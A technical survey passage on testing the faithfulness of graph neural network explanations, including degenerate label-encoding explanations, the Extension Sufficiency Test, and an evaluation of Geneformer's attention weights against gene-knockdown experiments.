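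*F-Fidelity* (2024), by several of the same researchers, combines random removal with some extra training on randomly masked inputs. This avoids class leakage because the masks do not come from any explanation. To check the scores, *F-Fidelity* degrades explanation methods step by step and tests whether the scores rank the versions correctly. This check is useful because it needs no annotated explanations, though it assumes that the undegraded version was good.

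Message suppression does not avoid distribution shift either. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, observe that setting messages to zero shrinks the total signal that moves through the network. If the suppressed edges carry 20% of the messages' squared length in the first layer, the average falls by 20% there, and further losses follow in later layers. They propose replacing a message $m$ with a mixture of itself and a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

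$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the original message), and the expected squared length is the same throughout.

On a task of counting the rings in a molecule, Luo and colleagues kept the annotated edges and disturbed the rest, either by suppression or with noise. Suppression degraded the prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale and noise by 0.02, which they count in favour of noise. When they kept random edges instead, the figures were 0.59 and 0.04, so with either operation, keeping the right edges was hardly better than keeping arbitrary ones. Noise did keep the network closer to its usual behaviour, but a test also has to separate good explanations from bad ones, and neither operation did so on this task.

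### The dispute over annotated subgraphs

Some benchmarks avoid removal tests by using artificial graphs, where researchers know which edges determine the label. BA-Shapes, a common one, attaches 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to a random graph. The network must decide whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them, and the edges of the house are annotated as the correct explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected to this practice in their 2021 paper *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The annotation records how the researchers generated the label, but a trained network may find the label in some other way. If it does, a faithful explanation will disagree with the annotation and score badly.

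BA-Shapes makes this likely. In the version that Shin and colleagues used, each node's input is its number of edges. The top of a house has two edges and each middle node has at least three, so a network might identify many nodes without using every edge of the house. They noticed that GATT mostly emphasized the edges of the house closest to the target node, and linked this to the objection by Faber and colleagues. Judged against the annotation, GATT's low emphasis on the other edges would count as a mistake, even if the network did not need those edges.

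Faber and colleagues designed a benchmark that leaves less room for alternative explanations. Some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the network must predict each node's distance from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the shortest path between the two nodes, and the evaluation covers only nodes with a single such path.

In both benchmarks, Shin and colleagues tested whether edges in the correct explanation receive higher scores than other edges. These are the AUROC figures for three-layer networks:

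| Ranking | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Average attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for the original network, but its attention weights were less informative. GATT found the infection path almost perfectly in the original network, while average attention in GATv2 did slightly worse than guessing.

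Zheng and colleagues prove a limited connection between explaining a network and explaining its task. Suppose that a small subgraph contains all the information in the graph about a network's prediction. If the network is accurate, a subgraph of the same size must contain nearly all the information about the true label. For a two-class task with an error rate of $\epsilon$, the missing information is at most

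$$h(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits, under a condition that holds for the annotations of several common benchmarks. With 1% errors this is 0.08 bits. With 10% errors it is 0.47 bits, almost half of everything there is to know about a two-class label. The guarantee is thus weak at ordinary levels of accuracy. It also doesn't rule out two different subgraphs that both determine the label, in which case the annotation may show one while the network uses the other.

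Some researchers want explanations to identify causes in the data rather than the network's own reasons. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) train new networks to concentrate on the nodes that an explanation marks, then measure their accuracy on graphs of a different kind, such as heavier molecules. The explanation method's score is the relative gain in accuracy, so a rise from 60% to 66% scores 10%. This test could help a chemist looking for the active part of a drug. But if a network relies on a misleading correlation, a faithful explanation of it should score badly, so a low score is not evidence of unfaithfulness.

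### Scores that disagree and perfection that says nothing

Azzolin and colleagues write the various fidelity scores in a common form. Each score averages the effect on the output of changing part of the graph in certain ways, and the scores differ in which changes are allowed and how the effect is measured. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, allowing different changes can move an explanation's score across the whole scale.

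To see whether this matters in practice, they used two tests to compare three networks that predict from an extracted subgraph. The first test could delete random edges outside the subgraph or replace everything outside it with material from another graph. The second only deleted a fixed number of edges. On graphs like the training data, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 in the first test, but GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82 in the second. The proof shows that rankings can reverse, but these scores are weak evidence that they do in practice, because the margins are about as large as the variation between random seeds.

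They also found that Fid+ systematically fails to penalize explanations for including useless edges. For example, if a one-layer network classifies the last node in a line where each node passes messages to the next, only the final edge can affect the prediction. An explanation containing just this edge has the same Fid+ as one containing the entire line, since removing either cuts off the last node. Robust Fidelity has the same fault, because its chance of deleting the important edge does not depend on how many useless edges the explanation includes.

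Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, set by the average size of graphs in the data set. If the explanation contains useless edges, some of the deletions fall on them, which lowers the score. They tested this on GSAT's explanations for artificial graphs, using the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. Robust Fidelity rose slightly with the larger explanation, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. Failing to penalize useless edges matters less for a full deletion curve, because useless edges near the top of the ranking delay the curve's drop.

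They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Their most surprising result is that such explanations are uninformative for injective networks, which give different outputs for graphs that differ in any relevant way. In these networks, removing any edge within reach of the target changes the output at least slightly. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole graph for graph classification, and everything within as many steps of the target as the network has layers for node classification. These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned.

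Injectivity is a design goal for networks such as GIN because it helps them tell graphs apart. Attention layers generally aren't injective. A node with one neighbour and a node with two identical neighbours can receive the same weighted average, just as a Transformer without positional information gives the same output for "perfect" and "perfect perfect". The theorem therefore does not apply directly to graph attention. Where it does apply, it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. A user who accepts small changes in the output can still have a short and informative explanation.

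Self-explainable networks can in principle give explanations that are both strictly faithful and informative, but Azzolin and colleagues found that popular designs also use information from outside the explanation. Many of them multiply messages by a learned edge score instead of removing low-scoring edges. An edge with a score of 0.1 still carries a tenth of its message, though a thresholded picture of the explanation leaves it out. Some also average over all nodes at the end, including those outside the explanation. On four data sets, GSAT's combined score for necessity and sufficiency ranged from 27 to 61 out of 100.

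Repairs helped in some cases. Restricting the final average to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Forcing low scores to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of the RAGE network from 33 to 46 on both an artificial and a molecular data set, without reducing accuracy. The same change reduced GSAT's accuracy on another artificial data set from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros make gradient-based training difficult. Even if nothing from outside the subgraph reaches the classifier, changing an edge outside it can lead the extractor to select a different subgraph, which may change the prediction.

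## Testing the tests on explanations known to be unfaithful

Researchers usually check a faithfulness score against annotated explanations, or against explanations that they have degraded step by step. Neither check shows whether the score can detect an explanation known to be unfaithful, and a score is hard to trust until someone has tested it on such explanations.

In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues studied explanations known to be unfaithful in self-explainable graph networks, where an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from it. These degenerate explanations encode the predicted label but do not show the features the network used to infer it. They are possible because the extractor can classify the graph itself, then choose a subgraph only to signal the label to the classifier.

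### Green and violet nodes

Their simplest data set consists of randomly connected red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, with no connections to the rest. Since both appear in every graph, they carry no information about the label. Yet a network that works as follows is always right:

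1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier outputs "positive" if it receives the violet node and "negative" if it receives the green one.

For a graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, the extractor selects the green node and the classifier outputs "negative". A user who sees the green node highlighted will conclude that green nodes make graphs negative.

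One could defend the explanation on the ground that the classifier really does receive nothing else. But this makes it faithful only to the last step, which is a lookup in a table with two entries. The counting takes place in the extractor, which uses every red and blue node and leaves them all out of the explanation. A network that relied only on the green and violet nodes could do no better than guess. The colours are also interchangeable, since a second network could use violet for negative graphs and green for positive ones and be just as accurate. (Class leakage in retraining tests has the same source, a selection that gives away the label.)

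### Why training permits it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a network can be optimal under the training objectives of five designs, called GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. A fixed rule determines every label, without noise.
2. There is an "anchor set", which contains a different node for each class, and every graph includes all of these nodes.
3. The extractor is "hard", meaning that it gives each node either a score of 1 or a fixed low value.
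4. The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, there is an extractor that selects the anchor node standing for the correct class, and a classifier that translates this node back into the label. Together they reach the lowest possible average training loss over all graphs. The part of the loss that measures wrong or uncertain predictions is zero because the network is always right and fully confident. Most of the designs also penalise large explanations, and a single node is the smallest explanation possible.

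The penalty can strongly favour the degenerate solution. For a hard extractor, SMGNN's penalty is a constant, set to 0.4 in the experiments, times the share of nodes in the explanation. In a graph with 51 red nodes, 49 blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, highlighting only the green node gives a penalty of 0.4 × 1/102, or about 0.004. Highlighting all 51 red nodes would show why the graph is negative, but it gives a penalty of 0.4 × 51/102, or 0.2.

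Few real data sets contain an anchor node for every class, so a second theorem uses subgraphs instead. Each class has its own collection of subgraphs, the collections do not overlap, and every graph contains at least one subgraph from its class's collection. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the honest explanation, a network that uses them to encode the class has a loss no higher than that of a network that gives the honest explanation, even if the subgraphs are uninformative.

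Both theorems show that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training will find them. The extractor must also be able to work out the label on its own, and a very simple one might not be.

### How existing scores performed

Azzolin and colleagues show that people who control a graph network's training can make it display misleading scores with little loss of accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues showed the same for attention models in 2020, in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. These models make good test cases because they are deliberately trained to give wrong explanations.

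The benchmark uses three designs: GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, which always selects a fixed share of the nodes. Their explanations highlight the green or violet node in the red-blue task, background pixels in handwritten digits converted into graphs, carbon or hydrogen atoms in MUTAG's molecules, and a comma or full stop in sentences. The comma and full stop appear in every sentence, so these explanations resemble those of the imaginary extractor that Hsia and colleagues described for text.

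To compare the scores, the benchmark turns each one into a verdict. A test of sufficiency rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 changes outside it alters the predicted class or leaves the network highly uncertain. A test of necessity rejects an explanation if changing it leaves the prediction the same. A good test should reject nearly all of these explanations, but several existing ones accepted nearly all of them on at least one data set. Their failures have different causes, most of which the red-blue network makes easy to see:

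- **Fid+** removes the explanation. It rejected only about 5% of the explanations on MUTAG. The classifier needs the highlighted atoms because they carry the code, so removing them changes the prediction. Any test of necessity has this problem.
- **Fid−** keeps only the explanation. If only the green node remains, there are no red or blue nodes, the tie counts as negative, and the prediction stays the same. The violet node fails the test, because the same tie changes a positive prediction to a negative one.
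- **Robust Fidelity**, in the version for sufficiency, deletes edges outside the explanation. This leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes as they were, so the test rejected almost nothing on the red-blue task.
- **Suf**, which some of the same researchers had used in 2025, swaps everything outside the explanation for the corresponding part of another graph with the same label. If the original graph has a red majority, so does the new one, and the extractor selects the green node again. Suf rejected between 0 and 3% on the red-blue task.

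On MUTAG, however, Suf rejected 99%. Attaching a few random atoms to the rest of another molecule produces a structure unlike anything in the training data, so the extractor's selection may well change. This could make Suf reject good explanations too. Success on one data set is therefore weak evidence of success on the next. Each score uses only certain kinds of changes, and whether these disturb the hidden computation depends on what that computation is.

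### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues propose a test that allows any deletion outside the explanation, whether of nodes, edges or both. They call it the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\,f(G')\big)$$

Here $G$ is the graph, $R$ is the explanation, $f$ is the whole network (extractor and classifier together), and $d$ measures how much two outputs differ. $G'$ can be any subgraph of $G$ that contains $R$. The test uses the largest change in output, whereas most earlier scores use an average, which can hide a rare but revealing change.

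In the graph with three red and two blue nodes, EST can keep the green node and one blue node and delete the rest. The network then outputs "positive", so EST rejects the green node as an explanation. Any two red nodes would pass, since the graph has only two blue nodes and a tie is negative. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a complete search accepts explanations like these, which contain nothing superfluous and preserve the prediction whatever is deleted outside them. It rejects an explanation that is only the smallest subgraph with the same prediction, such as the green node.

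A complete search is too slow for most graphs, so EST samples 50 subgraphs that contain the explanation. For each one, it keeps every other node with a probability of one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. Sampling probably explains why EST rejected only about 48% of the degenerate explanations on the red-blue task. With 32 red and 30 blue nodes, a random sample has a blue majority about 35% of the time, so 50 samples are practically certain to include one. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance is about 0.05% per sample and about 3% over all 50. With more samples, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on this task rose to about 65%, while the other scores gained little or levelled off at about 17%.

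A test that rejected every explanation would do perfectly on this benchmark, so Azzolin and colleagues also tried the scores on explanations that contain everything the network needs. These highlight all the nodes of the winning colour for the red-blue task, and the digit and its immediate surroundings for the digits. The table gives the share of explanations that Suf and EST rejected, with ranges covering the three designs.

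| Explanations | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate, MUTAG | 99% | 94–97% |
| Degenerate, red-blue task | 0–3% | about 48% |
| Sufficient, red-blue task | 76–93% | about 1% |
| Sufficient, digits | 35–86% | 1–7% |

On the red-blue task, Suf therefore accepts the bad explanations and rejects most of the good ones. Suppose the explanation is the three red nodes, and the other graph has 40 red and 30 blue nodes. Once its own explanation is removed, the other graph contributes only its 30 blue nodes. The combined graph has a blue majority, so the prediction changes, although no deletion within the original graph could have changed it.

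EST is clearly the better test on this evidence, but its result on MUTAG needs more caution. There is no matching check with good explanations on molecules, because nobody knows everything the network needs there. Deleting about half of a molecule's atoms also creates very unfamiliar inputs, and EST rejects an explanation if even one prediction changes. If each sample had an independent 5% chance of changing the prediction just because it was unfamiliar, 50 samples would lead EST to reject about 92% of explanations, good or bad. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but would rather reject some good explanations than miss deceptive ones. That preference is sensible for an auditor but not for a chemist who wants to know which of two explanations is better. Running EST on random explanations of the same size would help show how many rejections happen only because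 the inputs are unfamiliar.

EST also catches some wrong explanations that look right. In one digit-recognition experiment, the explanations included only the digit, but the networks also relied on two coloured pixels in the corners. Giving these pixels the colours of another class reduced SMGNN's accuracy from about 100% to 0.1%. EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and Fid− did equally well, while Robust Fidelity rejected none. For GSAT, EST rejected 54%, Fid− 45% and Robust Fidelity 16%.

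### Degenerate explanations without deliberate deception

Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs with their normal objectives to see whether the problem arises in ordinary training. The table gives rejection rates in per cent, averaged over several runs. The last column describes explanations the researchers inspected from individual runs.

| Task and network | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | Typical explanation |
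|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | One red or one blue node |
| Red-blue, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet nodes for negative graphs, nothing for positive ones |
| Red-blue, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | The violet node for one class, about one blue node for the other |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit and some background |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background pixels |
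| MUTAG, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | Common atoms such as carbon |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |
| Sentences, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation and stop words |

Degenerate explanations can therefore appear without any attempt to deceive. SMGNN classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting the background, which contains no information about which digit is shown. But the training was not entirely ordinary, because the settings for SMGNN and DIR often pushed them towards unusually small explanations. For the digits, the weight on SMGNN's size penalty was a hundred times its value in the earlier experiments. In the red-blue task, DIR had to select 1% of the nodes instead of 50%. The results show that strong pressure for small explanations can produce degenerate ones, but they don't measure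 how common the problem is in published models.

GSAT used its standard settings, and its explanations were less extreme. On the red-blue task, they highlighted nodes of the right colours, but usually of only one colour, so they did not show that the network has to count. On sentences, GSAT passed every test by highlighting everything. EST cannot detect unnecessary material, so a rejection rate near zero is reassuring only if the explanation is also short.

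### The guarantee behind GSAT

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT as a more reliable alternative to ordinary graph attention. GSAT's extractor gives each edge a probability, and during training the network keeps the edge with that probability. A penalty pulls all the probabilities towards a value such as 0.7, so that every edge is sometimes missing. If dropping an edge makes the prediction worse, training pushes that edge's probability towards 1. The explanation ranks the edges by these probabilities.

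Miao and colleagues claim "guaranteed interpretability" on the basis of a theorem about the quantity

$$I(G_S;Y)-\beta\,I(G_S;G)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $G_S$ the selected subgraph, $Y$ the label, $G$ the whole graph, and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. A good selection carries much information about the label and little about the rest of the graph. The theorem states that if a certain subgraph determines the label, selecting it maximises this quantity. It also requires the reverse, that the label determine the subgraph, apart from random noise. Graphs that contain either a house or a ring, with one shape for each class, can satisfy this condition. The red-blue task does not, because countless different mixtures of nodes are negative.

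Even where the condition holds, the theorem allows a second maximum. Suppose that houses and rings are equally common and that every graph also contains a green and a violet node. Selecting the house or ring gives one bit of information about the label and one bit about the graph, so the quantity is 1 − β. Selecting the green node for houses and the violet node for rings also gives one bit about each, and so the same value. The guarantee shows that the honest explanation is among the best solutions, but not that the network will select it, so it is compatible with the later theorem of Azzolin and colleagues.

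Miao and colleagues compared GSAT's rankings with annotated subgraphs. On MUTAG, GSAT reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.62 for GNNExplainer and 0.91 for the best other method. On BA-2Motifs, the data set of houses and rings, the figures were 0.987, 0.67 and 0.93. Strictly speaking, these scores measure plausibility. They still have some value for artificial graphs, because a network that is nearly always right must get its information from the house or ring, which GSAT does highlight. They don't show how well GSAT works on data sets without annotations, where people most need explanations.

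### Self-explainable networks against random subgraphs

Well before the 2026 benchmark, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, had found explanations of this kind to be less faithful than their design suggests. They tested GISST, which selects a subgraph through an attention layer, and three networks that classify a graph by its resemblance to learned examples, or prototypes. For every explanation they also scored a random subgraph of the same size. Their Fid− and Fid+ measure how often the network's answer changes from right to wrong or the reverse. These are some of the results:

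| Data set and network | Fid− (lower is better) | Fid−, random | Fid+ (higher is better) | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (molecules), PIGNN+P | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BBBP, GISST | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG, GISST | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs, PIGNN+P | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| BA-2Motifs, PIGNN+T | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

PIGNN+P, a prototype network, gave the best explanations on one data set, but its explanations were worse than chance on another, where it classified every graph correctly. Across the 14 combinations of network and data set, the explanations beat random subgraphs on Fid− in 11 cases but on Fid+ in only seven. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The study's version of MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so each test set contained about 19.

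Christiansen and colleagues suggest a reason for the prototype networks' failures. Such a network's prediction may follow faithfully from its prototypes, but translating the prototypes into nodes and edges is inexact. This resembles the red-blue case, where the explanation is true of the last step but false of the network as a whole.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, found a different fault in networks such as GSAT. An edge score of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the edge has a 50% chance of belonging to the explanation. The prediction should therefore be an average over many subgraphs, half of which contain the edge. To save time, the network runs once on a "soft" graph, in which it multiplies the edge's messages by 0.5. The two procedures agree only if the output is a linear function of the edge scores, and with more than one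 layer it is not. If a signal has to cross the same edge in two successive layers, its average strength over the sampled subgraphs is 0.5, because it arrives at full strength in half of them and not at all in the rest. In the soft graph, its strength is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly predictions respond to small changes in the extracted subgraph, and found a weaker response in existing networks than in a simulation of the correct average. Their alternative, GMT, trains the extractor with randomly sampled subgraphs and then trains a new classifier for it. GMT improved accuracy and agreement with annotated explanations by up to 10% on 12 benchmarks. This brings the scores closer to their intended meaning, but it doesn't prevent degenerate explanations. The theorem of Azzolin and colleagues covers GMT-lin, one version of GMT. A strong response to the scores doesn't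 rule out degenerate explanations either, because a classifier that relies on a code in the scores will also respond strongly when the code changes.

### Too little pressure or too much

Pressure for short explanations may encourage codes, but weak pressure can cause a different problem. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that explanations learned under weak pressure contain redundant edges, and that networks trained from different random seeds highlight different ones. They found this redundancy hard to eliminate, although combining the explanations of several networks reduced the harm. Combining them makes explanations more stable, but agreement among networks does not show that the explanation is faithful to any one of them.

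Even an accurate explanation can fail a faithfulness test. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that on some tasks, the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction gets a faithfulness score of zero. As with the "waste or boring" classifier, the explanation can be sufficient without being necessary, which makes the harmonic mean of its sufficiency and necessity scores zero.

Azzolin and colleagues describe a repair that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 in research on text classifiers. It trains an additional model to predict the label from everything outside the explanation, and trains the extractor to make this impossible. A green node would then be a bad explanation, because the label could still be predicted from the red and blue nodes outside it. However, the extractor must include every clue, even redundant or misleading ones. The repair also seems unreliable, since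 DIR contains a similar mechanism and still produced degenerate explanations.

The most recent repair uses differences between two sets of edge scores from the same network. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, feed an explanation back into the network that produced it and get a second set of scores, which often differs from the first. On BA-2Motifs, the edges of the annotated shape kept their scores, and mainly other edges' scores changed. Tai and colleagues suppose that the network marks some edges as important or unimportant based on those edges' own features, while the scores of the rest depend on the surrounding edges, whose weights change in the second pass. Stronger pressure for short explanations eventually made the important edges' scores unstable too, and at the highest setting, SMGNN's accuracy fell from at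 least 95% to 81%.

Their method, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changes:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the edge's scores in the first and second pass, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that an important edge scores 0.7 both times, while an unimportant one scores 0.8 and then 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the first stays at 0.7 and the second falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so their order is now correct. The method needs no further training and adds only 4 to 6% to the computation.

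Tai and colleagues report consistently better explanations, but they use the annotations to define which edges are important, so the explanations may be more plausible rather than more faithful. Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, if the red-blue network receives only its green node, the input contains no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the network selects the green node again.

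## Learned weights in biology, forecasting and imaging

Models such as scGPT and Geneformer are Transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Each gene is a token, so every attention weight links two genes, and some biologists read a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. A removal test would show only whether the model relies on that link. To check whether the regulation occurs in cells, researchers have to compare the weights with experiments on cells.

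Kendiukhov (2026) made this comparison in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, asking separately whether the weights predict what happens when experimenters disturb a gene and whether they pick out known regulatory links.

### Predicting the effects of a knockdown

The main data come from experiments in which Replogle and colleagues suppressed ("knocked down") one gene at a time in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells, and measured which other genes changed in activity. For each of 280 suppressed genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by the attention weights that an 18-layer version of Geneformer produced for untreated cells. If the weights reflect which genes control which others, the genes that changed in activity should rank above the rest.

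Kendiukhov compared this ranking with one based on the ordinary correlation between two genes' activity. Three further rankings each used only one property of the second gene: how much its activity varies from cell to cell, its average activity, or its dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which the measurement detects no activity. Kendiukhov then repeated the tests in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. The table gives AUROC scores, where guessing would score 0.5.

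| Ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| The three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |

In K562 cells, attention and correlation perform equally well, and variance performs much better than both. But the variance ranking is the same for every experiment, whichever gene the experimenters suppressed, much as the original graph attention network ranks neighbours in the same order for every node. Such a list can do well because some genes change easily. Suppose that ten different knockdowns all put the cell under stress, and the same 50 genes respond each time. A list of those 50 genes would predict the results of all ten experiments, but it would contain no information about which genes control which.

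A ranking of gene pairs therefore has to add predictive information beyond the properties of single genes. Kendiukhov combined the three properties in a regression and then added the attention weight. In K562 cells this changed the AUROC by −0.0004, and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. More flexible models and harder splits of the data gave essentially the same result.

Kendiukhov also matched each gene that changed with five unchanged genes of similar activity, variance and dropout rate. Among these, attention in K562 cells still scored 0.609, but adding it to the regression again changed nothing. These two results don't quite agree. The matching may have been imperfect. The regression also pools all 280 experiments, so it may miss differences that are informative only within a single experiment. At most, the weights seem to contain a small amount of information about pairs.

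### The contrary result in retinal cells

In RPE1 cells attention clearly beats correlation, which seems to contradict the K562 result. Part of the difference comes from the choice of layer. The K562 figure is for layer 13, which Kendiukhov chose in advance because it did best on brain data, while the RPE1 figure is for layer 15. Layer 15 also beat correlation in K562 cells, with a score of 0.743, and layer 13 was ahead by only 0.036 in RPE1 cells.

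Attention's lead over correlation also depends on which genes are ranked. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the preprint of the study, reports a check on 418 suppressed genes that are themselves among the 2,000 most variable in RPE1 cells. When all 3,309 genes were ranked, attention scored 0.699 on these experiments and correlation scored 0.723. When only the 2,000 most variable genes were ranked, attention rose to 0.762 and correlation fell to 0.593. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that attention's advantage is robust, but the choice of genes can also reverse which method scores higher.

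Attention's lead over correlation, whatever its size, does not seem to come from information about gene pairs. The combined gene properties score 0.942 in RPE1 cells, and adding attention raises this by 0.0001. Once Kendiukhov matched changed and unchanged genes, attention scored 0.568 and correlation 0.561, which left almost no lead. Kendiukhov concludes that attention is a better stand-in than correlation for the properties of single genes, which seems right. In another set of K562 experiments, which raised gene activity instead of suppressing it, attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

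### Known regulatory links

The weights could reflect regulation and still fail to predict the effects of knockdowns, because a cell may compensate for the loss of a regulator so that its real targets hardly change. Kendiukhov therefore also compared the weights with TRRUST, a database of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and their targets. In K562 cells, layer 15 separated the listed pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation. Pairs of proteins that physically interact stood out most in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.64.

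It is less clear how much of the TRRUST result reflects information about specific gene pairs. When Kendiukhov held the correlation between two genes' activity constant, 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST remained. But removing the part of the layer-13 weights that can be predicted from expression statistics lowered their score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the score for correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

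Another control randomly rewires the links in the reference network while keeping the number of links for each gene the same. A transcription factor with 30 known targets still has 30 afterwards, but different ones. A ranking that merely favours well-connected genes will do as well on the rewired networks as on the real one. For attention in K562 cells, rewired networks gave an average score of 0.63, so most of the 0.66 does not depend on which gene regulates which. The remaining difference was only just statistically significant.

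The preprint concluded that attention captures co-expression but not the regulation that people read into it. The published version is more favourable. It adds a test of nine transcription factors, each with at least four measurable targets. In layer 13, the true targets of all nine scored above chance, averaging 0.654. In RPE1 cells, however, the average over 54 transcription factors was 0.559, with wide variation between them.

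Kendiukhov recommends calculating edge scores separately within groups of similar cells and then combining the scores, and reports that this improves the recovery of known links by a factor of up to 1.85. But in the detailed results for Geneformer's own attention weights, the largest gain in AUROC was only 0.06, in one of the weaker layers, and layer 13 gained nothing.

### Disabling the "regulatory" heads

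Kendiukhov also tested whether particular attention heads are responsible for what the weights predict. Geneformer has 324 heads, 18 in each of its 18 layers. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well each recovers TRRUST links, disabled the top ones, and measured again how well the attention weights predict the K562 knockdowns. Other runs disabled random heads, whole layers of heads, or the feed-forward networks that follow the attention step in each layer. With nothing disabled, the score was 0.704.

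| Disabled part | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top 20 heads by TRRUST | −0.0003 |
| Top 50 heads by TRRUST | −0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | −0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 |
| All heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward network in layer 15 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward network in layer 8 | −0.0053 |

The score was 0.701 after disabling the 50 most "regulatory" heads and 0.697 after disabling 20 random heads. Kendiukhov infers that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones, and that the predictive information is spread redundantly throughout the network.

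The three exact zeros probably occur because the test reads its attention weights from layer 13. Its starting score of 0.704 is layer 13's score, whereas layer 15 scored 0.743. Geneformer computes layer 13's attention weights from the output of earlier layers, so nothing in layer 14 or 15 can affect them. Neither can the feed-forward network in layer 13, which runs after that layer's attention step. If so, the three scores would have stayed the same whatever the disabled parts do, and they are no evidence of redundancy. Disabling the feed-forward network in layer 8, which comes before layer 13, did lower the score.

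The same problem affects the comparison between ranked and random heads. TRRUST links are easiest to recover from the late layers, so the ranked list may contain many heads that come too late to affect the result. If Kendiukhov numbers the layers from 0, as the published profiles do, 13 of the 18 layers come before layer 13, so about 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads could affect the result. A fair comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers as the ranked ones. Disabling 50 random heads also did much less harm than disabling 20, so the effect evidently depends on which heads are drawn.

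Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had an effect by measuring how far they moved the network's internal vectors and its final output. Both moved, but a change in layer 15 also moves the final output without affecting layer 13, so this check cannot show that the exact zeros are meaningful. In the same check, replacing the attention in the top ten TRRUST heads with equal weights moved Geneformer's output about 23 times as far as doing the same to ten random heads.

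Of these measurements, this one comes closest to a test of faithfulness because it concerns the model's output, whereas the main score measures how well attention weights agree with laboratory experiments. The "regulatory" heads affect the output more than random heads do, although heads in late layers may have a larger effect simply because few layers remain to dilute it.

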